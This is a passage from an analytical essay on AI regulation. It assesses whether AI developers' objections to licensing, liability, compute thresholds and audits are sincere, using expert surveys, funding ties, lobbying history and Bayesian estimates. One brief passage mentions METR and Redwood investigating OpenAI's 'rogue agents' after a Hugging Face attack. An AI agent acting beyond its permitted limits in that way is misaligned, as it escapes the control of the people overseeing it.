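Tran and colleagues had expected that companies might overwhelm regulators with technical information, but found little sign of this in the comments. They suggested that businesses act as "issue advocates", who argue for one policy, and that civil society groups act as "honest brokers", who widen the range of options.

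The citation counts don't establish this, because the team did not record which policy a comment favoured or how it used a source. A civil society group that cited ten papers might have chosen only papers that agreed with it. The "website" category also includes technical reports that companies publish on their own sites, so the study may undercount the research that businesses cite. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, which suggests that some companies leave the detailed argument to the groups that represent them.

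The study also covers federal consultations on all kinds of AI, and many of the businesses that commented would never train a frontier model. It therefore does little to show whether OpenAI or Anthropic offers less evidence than its critics do.

Even for those companies, a low citation count would be weak evidence of insincerity. Anthropic's July 2024 letter cited little research, but it described what happened when the company applied its own safety policy to a product, which few outsiders could have known. OpenAI's warning that companies might leave California rested largely on a letter from a member of Congress. Anthropic's account was more useful to a legislator, but no one could tell that by counting citations.

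Where sources come from may matter more than how many there are. In the study, 38 of 779 commenters made over half of all self-citations, meaning citations of their own organisation's work. Only ten of the 38 were businesses, so an agency guarding against one-sided evidence would have to check universities and campaign groups too.

### Public letters compared with anonymous surveys

Outside audits had almost unanimous support in the 2023 survey and met little opposition in the letters. The main academic critics of SB 1047 were looking for faults in the bill but did not attack its audit clause. One of the few complaints about outside checks on the veto letter came from the head of an energy start-up, who did not believe in third-party certification of models. A developer that rejected all outside audits would find little support in either the survey or the letters.

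Unlike most of the surveys, letters record a judgement on a complete law, including who enforces it and how large the fines are. They are also signed, so readers can look up a signatory's investments and check whether that person takes the same view of the next bill.

About 80 academics supported SB 1047 and ten signed the veto letter, but these counts can't be used to work out the ratio of expert opinion, because nobody knows how many people saw a letter and declined to sign. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 researchers support a bill and 400 oppose it. If 5% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents sign letters, the supporters will have 30 names and the opponents 40, and the minority will look larger. Public Now also mentions a statement against SB 1047 from researchers across the University of California, which would change the count.

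Anonymity also helps people be candid. A PhD student may not want to contradict a supervisor's public position, and an engineer may not want to contradict an employer. In the 2023 survey, lab staff could rate a safety practice high or low without anyone at work finding out. The employees who publicly supported SB 1047 took a greater risk, so their sincerity is easier to believe, but they may not have been typical of their colleagues.

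Surveys can also ask what people would ideally want. Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell called SB 1047 a bare minimum, so their support shows what they would accept but not how much further they would go. An opponent's signature is just as hard to interpret, since the opponent could have thought that the bill went too far, covered the wrong models, or had one badly written clause. A researcher could separate these reasons by asking signatories on both sides to rate each clause anonymously and then say which change would have made them switch sides.

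## How independent the independent experts are

Comparing a company's objections with experts' views is useful only if the experts have little to gain or lose from the rule. Some professors who opposed SB 1047 had founded AI companies, which is easy to look up. Research grants, past jobs and foundation money are much more common among experts and harder to trace.

### Company money in universities

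Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, examined the funding of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 they had enough information to classify, 77 (52%) had at some point received a grant or award directly from a large technology company, such as Google or Microsoft. Among professors who had published on the ethics or social effects of AI, the share was 58% (19 of 33). When they also counted graduate funding and past work, including internships, the shares rose to 84% and 97%.

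These percentages leave out professors whose funding was unclear. If none of the 118 unclassified professors had direct company funding, the overall share would be 29%, and if all of them did, it would be 73%. The count covers whole careers, so a single student internship puts a professor in the 84%. The study doesn't show that companies singled out people who study ethics, since 48 of the 83 AI researchers with known funding (also 58%) had direct company funding. It covered no law or policy departments, so it is a poor guide to the finances of the law professors who argue about liability.

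Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, measured company funding by paper rather than by person, using the funding acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers with company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year in their data.

The two counts are compatible, since a professor with one Google award may publish fifty papers funded by others. The 9% is a minimum because it leaves out company employees who acknowledge no separate funding, and because the database did not include the NeurIPS conference, which depends heavily on industry money.

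Some authors also fail to disclose their ties. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's research blog named more than 1,000 people who had received grants or fellowships from the company, but they found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's money. Because the first figure counts people and the second counts publications, the difference doesn't show how many recipients failed to disclose their funding. But the team also found authors who named a company as their funder and still declared no competing interests.

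### Foundations that pay for safety research

Much of the money for work on catastrophic risk comes from philanthropy. The largest source is probably Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It gives away mainly the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. At the time, Coefficient Giving (2025) put its total giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion, most of it for causes other than AI. It has also conceded that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

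The foundation financially supported the Rethink Priorities survey and Carpenter and Ezell's work on drug approval. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which defended compute thresholds.

Coefficient Giving has personal links to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded it as Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of the company's founders. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and noted that the OpenAI Foundation had hired one of his colleagues (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

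Independent experts may also come to have financial links to the companies they check. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026 Transformer estimated that this would come to about $37.8 billion if the company went public at its valuation at the time. Some of that would probably go to groups that check AI companies' work. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that money for outside scrutiny would then depend on the share prices of the companies under scrutiny.

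OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a non-profit, alongside METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Redwood's grant came from Coefficient Giving, whose money has so far come mostly from Facebook shares, so the dependence on AI companies is mainly a prediction about future funding.

METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, but Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. Anyone who cites Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute as an argument against compute thresholds should mention that funding, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

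### Moving between jobs

Experts also move between universities, governments, foundations and companies. Cédric O was a senior French official known for criticising the technology industry. He later co-founded Mistral, a French AI developer, and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it, according to Wei, Ezell and colleagues in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* Abdalla and Abdalla describe a George Mason University professor who wrote research indirectly funded by Google. He criticised antitrust scrutiny of Google shortly before joining the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law. Karnofsky moved from a foundation to Anthropic, where he led the 2026 rewrite of its safety policy.

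None of these moves shows that anyone traded an opinion for a job. But they show a gap in the usual definition of an independent expert, which covers people's current jobs but not the ones they hope to get. A researcher who expects to apply to Anthropic next year has a reason to soften criticism of its proposals. One expert told Wei and colleagues that few credible leaders in AI policy both lacked industry ties and would not seek an industry job after working in government.

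People also go to work for regulators. Berger said that regulators could later hire the kind of technical experts whom philanthropy supports. Those experts may benefit if a new law creates an agency.

### Interests that favour stricter rules

Some interests favour regulation, although discussions of conflicts of interest usually concentrate on company money. Ball lists groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers, health-care businesses and media companies, and expects them to lobby a central regulator too. Rival companies can also fund criticism. Google has questioned the work of the Campaign for Accountability, a non-profit that criticised it, because Oracle was one of the group's funders.

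Mandatory audits would bring audit firms more work, but the firms also want to keep the developers who hire them as clients. They would therefore profit most from audits that are required and easy to pass. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which proposes that governments license private regulators, warns that these regulators might help AI companies cheat on the government's goals.

Funders who worry about catastrophe have a less obvious influence. A researcher whose salary depends on one may find it awkward to conclude that the danger is small. But Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused the foundation Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the foundation serves Anthropic's interests. She has a stake in this, and the foundation could have had other reasons. Still, if she is right, its money would encourage support for tests and audits more than for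 a pause.

| Interest | Rules it probably favours | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Grants, shares or a job from a large AI developer | Light ones | A developer might gain from a licence that smaller rivals can't afford |
| Grants from a foundation worried about catastrophe | Strict ones for frontier models | A funder close to a developer may prefer rules that don't slow it down |
| Work as an auditor or evaluator | Compulsory audits | Firms that depend on developers for work may want lenient ones |
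| A profession that AI threatens | Strict ones for AI at work | Rules about training runs may do little to protect its jobs |

An expert can be independent on one question about how to design AI rules and not on another. An auditor, for example, has little financial stake in whether a threshold is 10^25 or 10^26 operations, unless the lower threshold would bring in many more clients.

### Manufactured dissent

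If disagreement among experts makes a company's objection look more sincere, companies have a reason to create it. Tobacco companies did this for decades. In 1954 they ran an advertisement in more than 400 American newspapers promising to cooperate with public-health experts, although they accepted internally that studies linked smoking to lung cancer. They also set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research. In 1986 the council claimed that it had given more than $130 million to independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually chose the projects, which included research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

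The tobacco company Philip Morris also looked for European scientists with no previous industry ties who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. A check for past funding would not have flagged these scientists when the company first approached them.

Fossil-fuel companies had similar private knowledge. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how Exxon's researchers accurately predicted global warming in the late 1970s, but the company didn't disclose the findings. The industry later encouraged doubt about climate science. It also sponsored work on personal carbon footprints, which shifted attention from producers to consumers.

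A company can produce the same effect without persuading anyone to lie, by funding researchers whose honest views and methods already suit it and not interfering in their work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection." Suppose 20 of 100 researchers oppose audit mandates, and each of the 100 publishes one paper a year. If a company gives ten of the opponents enough money to publish three papers a year each, opponents will write 40 of the 120 papers, or a third, although they are still a fifth of the researchers.

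Something similar happened in heart medicine, where drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that certain drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. Some of those scientists became prominent because of the funding.

Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that the comparison between tobacco and technology companies is imperfect. AI's harms are harder to identify than lung cancer, and lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' intentions, whereas nobody has comparable documents from AI companies. The comparison is also imperfect for the four instruments, because tobacco companies were hiding the answer to a factual question, while no company has a secret study showing the best liability rule. The tobacco record is more relevant to information that developers control, such as the results of their own safety tests.

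In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts about how much companies had influenced policy. The experts worked in government, universities and think tanks, and none then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In ten interviews, experts described companies influencing policy through academia. They mentioned companies setting the agenda for debate in 15 interviews and lobbying in 13.

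Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already in a state of "regulatory capture", which Wei and colleagues define as policy that harms the public interest because of industry influence. Most worried that influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, although that fear is behind much of the academic opposition to licensing. The sample was small and not random, so the interviews give good examples of how influence works but can't measure how common it is. Ezell also examined drug approval with Carpenter.

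In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined 100 articles about AI policy and found 249 cases that matched their list of capture patterns. One of the most common patterns was the claim that regulation stifles innovation. But an economist with no company ties might believe that too, so the claim alone doesn't show whether a company is behind it.

### Whether a tie shows that a view was bought

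A scholar with company funding can reasonably reply that the company funded them because of views they already held. The people who study these ties largely agree. Abdalla and Abdalla think the vast majority of academic work comes from well-intentioned researchers, and one of Wei's interviewees said companies could support people who already sincerely shared their commitments.

People with ties to companies also criticise them. At a conference on AI ethics, another interviewee asked a group of strong critics of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had. Hinton, who used to work for Google, wants a licensing system that Google would have to obey.

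The reply works well for judging an argument. If a Google-funded professor argues that compute is a poor measure of danger, other researchers can check the argument without knowing who funded it. The reply works less well for counting experts. In the example of the 100 researchers, a count of papers would have exaggerated the opposition even though nobody changed their opinion for money.

### Whom to count

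Excluding every expert who has ever had a tie to a large technology company isn't practical. Of the 33 professors in *The Grey Hoodie Project* who wrote about AI ethics and had known funding, only one had no such tie. A sensible minimum is to apply the usual definition of an independent expert and record the grants and recent employers of everyone who meets it.

The next step is to count opinions with and without the experts who have recorded ties. Suppose 30 of 100 experts object to a clause, including 20 of the 40 with company grants and 10 of the 60 without. Leaving out the experts with grants lowers the share who object from 30% to about 17%, and anyone using the survey should report both figures. The same test works for philanthropy. If most supporters of a rule have grants from one foundation, anyone citing that support should also report it without them.

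Experts shouldn't be excluded automatically because of philanthropic ties. Those who share a company's fear of catastrophe are also the most likely to have received funding from Coefficient Giving. Excluding everyone with that funding could leave a group that opposes the rule mainly because its members doubt the danger.

Conflicts of interest should be judged separately for each design point. An employee of an audit firm, for example, could count as independent on liability but not on whether audits should be compulsory. The judgments should preferably be made before anyone sees how the experts voted, because afterward people may look harder for conflicts among experts whose answers they dislike.

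The initial list of experts should come from a source that doesn't favour either side, such as everyone who published on the subject in a given period. The experts a company cites are a poor starting point because the company chose them. The most-cited researchers are also a poor starting point, because they probably include a higher share of people with company funding than the field as a whole. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 2% of papers with no acknowledged funding.

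Missing information should count as unknown, not as proof of independence. Abdalla and Abdalla could not establish direct funding for 44% of the professors they looked up. An anonymous survey could narrow that gap by asking respondents about their grants, shares, recent jobs and current job applications.

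## What expert disagreement can show about a company's sincerity

We can't tell why a company objects to a clause just by counting the experts who object to it. We also need to know roughly how often a company would object purely because of the cost.

Suppose 200 developers face the same clause. Half judge it on its merits, much as independent experts would, and half judge it only by what it would cost them. If 45% of experts object to the clause, about 45 of the 100 merit-minded developers will too. Suppose 90 of the cost-minded developers also object, while the other ten keep quiet because the clause barely affects them or because opposition would look bad. Then about 45 of the 135 objectors, or 33%, are sincere. If only 5% of experts object, about five of the 95 objectors are sincere, or about 5%.

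### Why an objection usually counts against a company

The same reasoning works for other numbers. Let *d* be the share of independent experts who object, and *s* the chance that a strategic company objects. Then:

odds of sincerity after the objection = odds before it × *d* / *s*

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. In the example, the odds before the objection (the prior odds) are even, or 1. With *d* at 0.45 and *s* at 0.9, the odds fall to 0.5, a probability of one in three.

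A company's objection is therefore more likely to be sincere when experts are divided than when nearly all of them accept the clause. The objection still lowered the estimated probability of sincerity from 50% to 33%, because a cost-minded developer was twice as likely to object as a merit-minded one. An objection raises the estimate only if *d* is greater than *s*. People who argue that a company is probably sincere because respectable scholars agree with it tend to miss this.

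Nobody has measured *s*, and it must vary with the cost of the rule. A company might oppose a pause in development nearly every time, but oppose a light audit that costs a fraction of a percent of revenue much less often. The table shows the chance that an objection is sincere, starting from even odds.

| Share of experts who object | Strategic company objects 90% of the time | 50% of the time | 20% of the time |
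|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 33% | 47% | 69% |
| 20% | 18% | 29% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 9% | 20% |

The result depends as much on the starting odds as on *s*. With *s* at 0.9, someone who was 75% confident that a company judged rules on their merits would end up 60% confident if 45% of experts shared its objection, and 14% confident if 5% did. The odds in the first case are nine times those in the second, and that ratio would hold for any starting odds and any *s*, as long as they are the same for both clauses. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing a company's objections with each other than for estimating how likely any one of them is to be sincere.

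A company's decision to lobby may be evidence of its sincerity. According to Econlib, an economics website, most firms have no realistic chance of changing policy on broad issues such as education, so a purely selfish firm would save its money and let others lobby. Firms that lobby on such issues anyway may believe what they say. This argument is weaker for frontier developers because there are so few of them that each has more to gain from defeating a rule. Suppose a rule would cost an industry $5 billion, shared equally among its firms, and a $5 million campaign would raise the chance of defeating it by one percentage point. If the industry had 1,000 firms, the campaign would save each one $50,000 on average, so no firm would profit from funding it alone. If it had only five, each would save $10 million on average, twice the campaign's cost.

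The formula also assumes that a merit-minded company would object as often as outside experts do. It might object more often, because people who choose to build AI may be more optimistic about it, or because its staff have learned from experience that a required test doesn't work. If such a company were one and a half times as likely to object as an outside expert, the 33% would become 43%. Anonymous surveys of lab staff could help estimate this difference, although the answers would reflect self-interest as well as inside knowledge.

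### Comparing like with like on risk

A developer that warns of catastrophe can't rely on the reasons of people who think the danger is exaggerated. Suppose that 50 of 100 experts accept that AI could cause a catastrophe and 50 doubt it. Ten of those who accept it and 35 of those who doubt it object to a licensing clause. Overall, 45% of the experts object, but only 20% of those who agree with the developer about the danger do. Using 20% instead of 45% lowers the estimated probability that the developer's objection is sincere from 33% to 18%.

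A developer that has always doubted the danger should be compared with experts who also doubt it, 70% of whom object, and its estimate would be 44%. This comparison may seem to reward a company for playing down the risk, and the company's stated view of the risk could be strategic too, so it matters whether it tells investors, recruits and legislators the same thing.

The smaller comparison group also makes the result less precise. If ten of 50 experts object, the true share in the wider field could plausibly be between about 11% and 33%, which would put the estimate of sincerity between 11% and 27%.

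The main obstacle is that neither the surveys of safety practices and thresholds nor the broader surveys published this breakdown. Adding one question about risk to the next survey would provide the missing data.

### Objecting to all four instruments

Suppose half of all experts oppose each of licensing, liability, compute thresholds and mandatory audits, and a company opposes all four. If experts' views of the four instruments are independent, only about 6% of experts (0.5⁴) will oppose them all, and we can assume a sincere company is equally unlikely to do so. A strategic company with a 90% chance of opposing each one will oppose all four about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If we began by thinking the company was equally likely to be sincere or strategic, its opposition to all four lowers the chance that it is sincere to about 9%.

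Experts' views on the four instruments might instead be correlated, perhaps because some experts distrust all regulation of AI. In the extreme case, the same half of experts would oppose all four. If a strategic company still decides about each instrument separately, the calculation then gives 43%. That is higher than the 36% for a company that opposes just one instrument, because a strategic company, which decides by cost, might have found at least one of the four cheap enough to accept. If a strategic company would also oppose either all four or none, the last three objections add no information and the figure is 36% again.

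No published survey results cover all four instruments, so nobody knows which case is closest to the truth. But scholars who criticise one instrument often prefer another. Weil, for example, prefers liability, and Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a spending threshold. If these scholars are typical, fewer than 6% of experts oppose all four instruments.

The share of experts who reject all four instruments also can't exceed the share who reject the least controversial one. Only one of 51 respondents to the 2023 survey disagreed with outside audits of powerful models. More experts may oppose a legal mandate for audits, but if the same share did, a company that rejected all four instruments would have at most about a 3% chance of being sincere, however strongly expert opinions were correlated.

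A company can appear more sincere by accepting an instrument that would constrain it. Suppose it opposes three instruments and supports the fourth, and that opinions are independent. If a strategic company would support the fourth only 10% of the time, the estimated probability that the company is sincere rises from 9% to 46%. If the fourth constrains companies so little that a strategic one would support it half the time, the estimate rises only to about 15%. A developer that accepted only an audit against its own undemanding framework would be closer to the second case.

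### An objection to compute thresholds

This method needs more detailed data than the survey of thresholds provides. Schuett and colleagues reported only average scores for using compute to select systems for scrutiny (-0.167 in the private sector and 0.788 outside it), so we have to estimate how many people objected.

If the outside group had 33 members, as the reported scores suggest, the averages mean that at most 13 of them (39%) disagreed, since the others could not have given more than 2. It is also possible that none did. A plausible number is five, or 15%.

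Suppose a large developer opposes even this limited use of compute. Assuming even starting odds and an *s* of 0.9, the chance that the developer is sincere is 14% using the 15% figure and 30% using the 39% figure. The objection therefore counts against the developer's sincerity across the whole range, as long as a strategic developer would object as often as assumed.

The private-sector answers can be used for a rough check without guessing *s*. Suppose that five of the 12 private-sector respondents disagreed, which is again an assumption. At the outsiders' rate of 15%, about 1.8 of the 12 would have disagreed anyway, so roughly 36% of the private-sector objections need no special explanation. The rest could come from commercial interest, from knowledge that outsiders lack, or from differences in who chooses to work at a company.

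The second figure is higher partly because it describes individuals who answered anonymously, while the first assumes a company that would object nine times in ten if it cared only about cost. Neither figure should carry much weight. A private-sector average of -0.167 could come from anywhere between one and eight objectors out of 12, and the survey team has the answers that would show how many there were.

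### An objection to SB 1047

Anthropic's objection to enforcing SB 1047's safety standards before any harm occurred is a better test of sincerity, because the company gave a reason for it. Anthropic said nobody yet knew which practices worked.

Around the time of the veto, experts who answered the thresholds survey mostly agreed with Anthropic's premise that it was unclear which safeguards would be adequate for a given level of capability (an average of 1.13, according to Schuett and colleagues). But they agreed even more strongly that government authorities should be able to enforce thresholds (1.46). Many of them must have accepted the premise without thinking that enforcement should wait.

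No survey covered the clause itself. If we assume that 40% of experts who share Anthropic's view of the risk would have objected to the clause, and keep the earlier assumptions, the chance that the objection was sincere is 31%.

Anthropic also offered stronger liability for catastrophes in exchange. If half of sincere critics but only one in five strategic critics would make such an offer, it would multiply the odds of sincerity by 2.5 and raise the estimate to 53%. If the offer cost so little that strategic critics would make it almost as often as sincere ones, and it multiplied the odds by only 1.2, the estimate would be 35%.

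All of these inputs are guesses, but they show that the alternative a company proposes to a clause can be as informative as the number of experts who dislike the clause. By the same calculation, a company that opposed the clause and offered no alternative would look less sincere.

### Comparing what companies say in different settings

Political scientists, mostly in work on the history of social policy, have studied the related question of whether a business that supports a reform really wants it or has merely accepted that it is coming. They would call a company truthful if it opposed a rule because of the cost and said it was opposed, even if it invented the reasons it gave. The question about AI companies is narrower, because it concerns whether the reasons they give are their real ones.

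Broockman (2012), in *The “Problem of Preferences”*, argued that the main American business groups did not want Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, at all, although they appeared to favour part of it in 1965. A representative of the National Association of Manufacturers, for example, wrote that industry could strongly support one of its provisions. The Democrats' landslide in 1964 had made some version of the programme almost inevitable, so the business groups and their allies backed limited alternatives to head off a larger scheme. Some opponents of Medicare even complained that the government's bill did not go far enough.

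AI developers could use that tactic too. A developer that opposed a light audit mandate by arguing that the audits were too shallow would sound like a demanding safety researcher. Its objection would be more believable if it had asked for deeper audits before anyone proposed light ones.

Broockman lists four reasons why political actors misstate what they want. They may support a tolerable outcome to avoid a worse one, trade support for a seat in negotiations, shape a law now to influence later politics, or hold back support to win concessions. The last reason complicates the expert benchmark, because a company might oppose a bill it prefers to no bill. The company would then be exaggerating its dislike of the bill, even if it sincerely wanted the change it requested.

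His remedy is to compare what the same actor says to different audiences and at different times. For Medicare, he could use minutes of closed committee sessions, recordings of President Johnson's telephone calls and the papers of business associations. His later article, *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences*, again recommends tracking how stated preferences change with the strategic situation. This approach has not ended the argument. Peter Swenson, who thinks business often wanted the welfare state to grow, also cites private communications.

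Outsiders know much less about AI companies' private discussions than about their public positions, which they can compare over time. OpenAI opposed state rules in 2024 but asked California for a stronger law in 2026. It may have learned something from the Hugging Face attack. It may also have expected stricter rules after the attack and wanted to influence them. A company that changed its mind on the merits should keep asking for a strong law after public pressure fades, and sometimes ask for more than legislators already plan to pass.

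### Borrowed arguments

A company that opposes a bill because of its cost can search the literature for a better reason and find most of the arguments it needs. Hooker offers a case against compute thresholds, Ramakrishnan offers one against strict liability, and Carpenter and Ezell raise doubts about an FDA for AI.

Borrowing affects the calculation only slightly, because setting *s* at 0.9 already means that a company acting on cost will nearly always find something to object to. If borrowing raised *s* to 1, the estimate for a clause that 45% of experts reject would fall only from 33% to 31%.

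Borrowing is more misleading when the clause seems harmless to the company. Suppose a bill contains a vague definition that 45% of experts dislike and an audit rule that only 5% dislike. Because the definition doesn't hurt the company, an observer might assume a strategic company would object to it only 10% of the time, and put the chance of sincerity at 82%. But if the company wants to defeat the bill because of the audit rule, it may choose the definition as its public complaint. The true chance that a strategic company objects to the definition (*s*) is then closer to 90%, and the chance of sincerity is 33%.

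Legislators can detect this by fixing the definition and seeing whether the company becomes friendlier to the bill or finds another complaint. They can't always change the bill first, but they can ask the company to say in writing whether it would support the bill with the new definition.

Tran and colleagues' study of federal comments on AI offers some evidence of how often companies borrow from research. Businesses cited 83% fewer research articles than websites, so most did not claim to speak for researchers. When they did cite research, about 84% of it came from outside their own organisation, judging by the authors' affiliations. We would expect a high share of outside research both from companies that borrow arguments and from companies that read widely.

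Companies can also pay for the appearance of agreement. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched comments on proposed US federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with donations from the charitable foundations of large companies. A non-profit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if that company's foundation had donated to it in the preceding year. Its comments were also closer in content to the company's than other non-profits' comments were, even after accounting for how similar the pair usually were.

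The government seemed to notice the apparent agreement. When a company's recent grantees had also commented, the agency's discussion of its final rule more closely resembled the company's comment. Bertrand and colleagues suggested that non-profits might change their comments in return for money, or that companies might fund non-profits that already agree with them on the current issue. In both cases, officials who didn't know about the donation could be misled into counting the non-profit as a separate voice.

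The study covers all kinds of federal rules, so it doesn't show that AI companies do this. But it is a strong reason not to calculate *d* from public comments or open letters. A survey that invites every researcher in a field avoids one of the two problems, because researchers can take part whether or not they are funded. It doesn't solve the other problem, which is that money may have changed what they think.

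### Beliefs shaped by interest

Some companies may sincerely believe the arguments that suit them. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions that assigned experienced debaters to one side of a motion at random. The debaters came to favour their side's version of the facts and grew more confident in its position. The effect persisted even after they had heard both sides for an hour, and even when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies.

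A lobbyist or executive who argues against audits for years has more time than a debater to be persuaded by their own arguments, and more to gain from believing them. So when staff members sound convinced, or say the same thing in private as in public, that is weak evidence that the company reached its view on the merits.

Motivated belief is hard to classify by asking whether a company would still object if the rule cost it nothing. The company might keep objecting because it now believes the argument, even though it might never have formed that belief if it had never expected the rule to cost it anything. It is more useful to ask whether the company would have objected if it had never expected a cost, because this tests whether its interest produced the objection.

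We can add motivated believers to the calculation. Imagine 300 developers, 100 of each kind, and assume that 80 of the motivated believers object. If 45% of experts object, 45 of the 215 objectors, or 21%, reached their view on the merits. If 5% of experts object, 5 of the 175 objectors did, or 3%. Expert disagreement still changes the estimate a good deal, but it only helps us tell objections that depend on interest from those that don't, and can't show whether a company is pretending or has convinced itself.

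A legislator deciding how much a company's opposition adds to the evidence against a bill may not need to know whether the company is sincere, because its interests produced its position either way. Sincerity matters more for predicting what the company will do next. If a trial showed that audits worked, a company that believed its argument against them might change its mind, while one that was pretending would look for a new argument. A sincere company would also probably act in private as it speaks in public.

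Private conduct is the best evidence of sincerity, and finance provides the clearest example. After the American housing crash, many people suspected that bankers had sold mortgage investments they knew were bad. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, checked whether mid-level managers in that business had been cautious with their own homes in 2004 to 2006. On average, the managers neither timed the market nor held back from it, and some groups were particularly aggressive in increasing their exposure to housing. They seem to have believed in the boom. In the Tuck School of Business's *What the Bankers Knew*, Cheng suggests that the bubble's hype may have blinded them to warning signs.

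How an AI developer manages its own risks can similarly show whether it believes what it says. A company that calls dangerous-capability tests too immature for the law, but uses them to decide its own releases, seems insincere, like a banker who praises the housing market while selling his house. If it also ignores the tests internally, it probably believes that they don't work. Even then, its conduct shows only that the belief is sincere. The bankers were sincerely confident too, but their confidence may have come from working in an industry that paid them to be confident.

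### Different reasons for the same objection

Experts and a company may reject the same clause for unrelated reasons, as happened with SB 1047. Some experts also object because they want a stricter rule. A researcher who rejects a yearly audit because audits should be continuous doesn't support a developer that thinks yearly is too often, so a count of experts who support the company's objection should include only those who want a looser rule.

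A stricter count would include only experts who give the company's own reason. Suppose 45% of experts object to a clause, but only 10% object for the company's reason, that the standards are immature. A strategic company could have chosen several other reasons, so the 10% should be compared with the chance that it would pick this one. If that chance is 30%, the odds of sincerity are 0.1 to 0.3, which is a 25% chance. Using the earlier *s* of 0.9 instead would give an unfairly low 10%.

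Both the broad count and the narrow one can therefore be used if *d* and *s* describe the same thing. The narrow count is more informative but requires a survey of people's reasons. From a plain count of objectors, it is safer to conclude that a reasonable person could oppose the clause, not that the company opposes it for the reasons a reasonable person would have.

### Sincere objections that are wrong

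We can't judge whether an objection is correct by estimating how sincere the company is. If experts split 45% to 55% over a clause, many of them must be wrong about it, and most of those are presumably sincere. A company might also raise a valid objection for selfish reasons. For example, it might correctly point out that a definition in a bill is too vague to enforce, but do so only to delay the bill.

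Medicare shows how little motive can matter to the result. John Byrnes, the senior Republican on the House committee that handled the bill, designed a voluntary insurance plan for doctors' visits as an alternative to the government's proposal. Broockman treats support for such alternatives as strategic. The committee's chairman unexpectedly added Byrnes's plan to the bill instead of choosing between the two proposals, and the plan became Part B of Medicare.

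Sincerity matters most for claims that other people can't check. In *Astroturf*, Lyon and Maxwell describe models of lobbying in which an interest group can credibly share unverifiable information if its preferences are not too far from the decision-maker's. They argue that in many lobbying situations firms can't do this. When Anthropic told California that its own safety policy had proved ambiguous in practice, few outsiders could confirm it, so legislators had reason to ask whether the company was being candid. Anyone can compare scores to check Hooker's claim that small models often outperform larger ones, so that claim is no weaker if a company repeats it insincerely.
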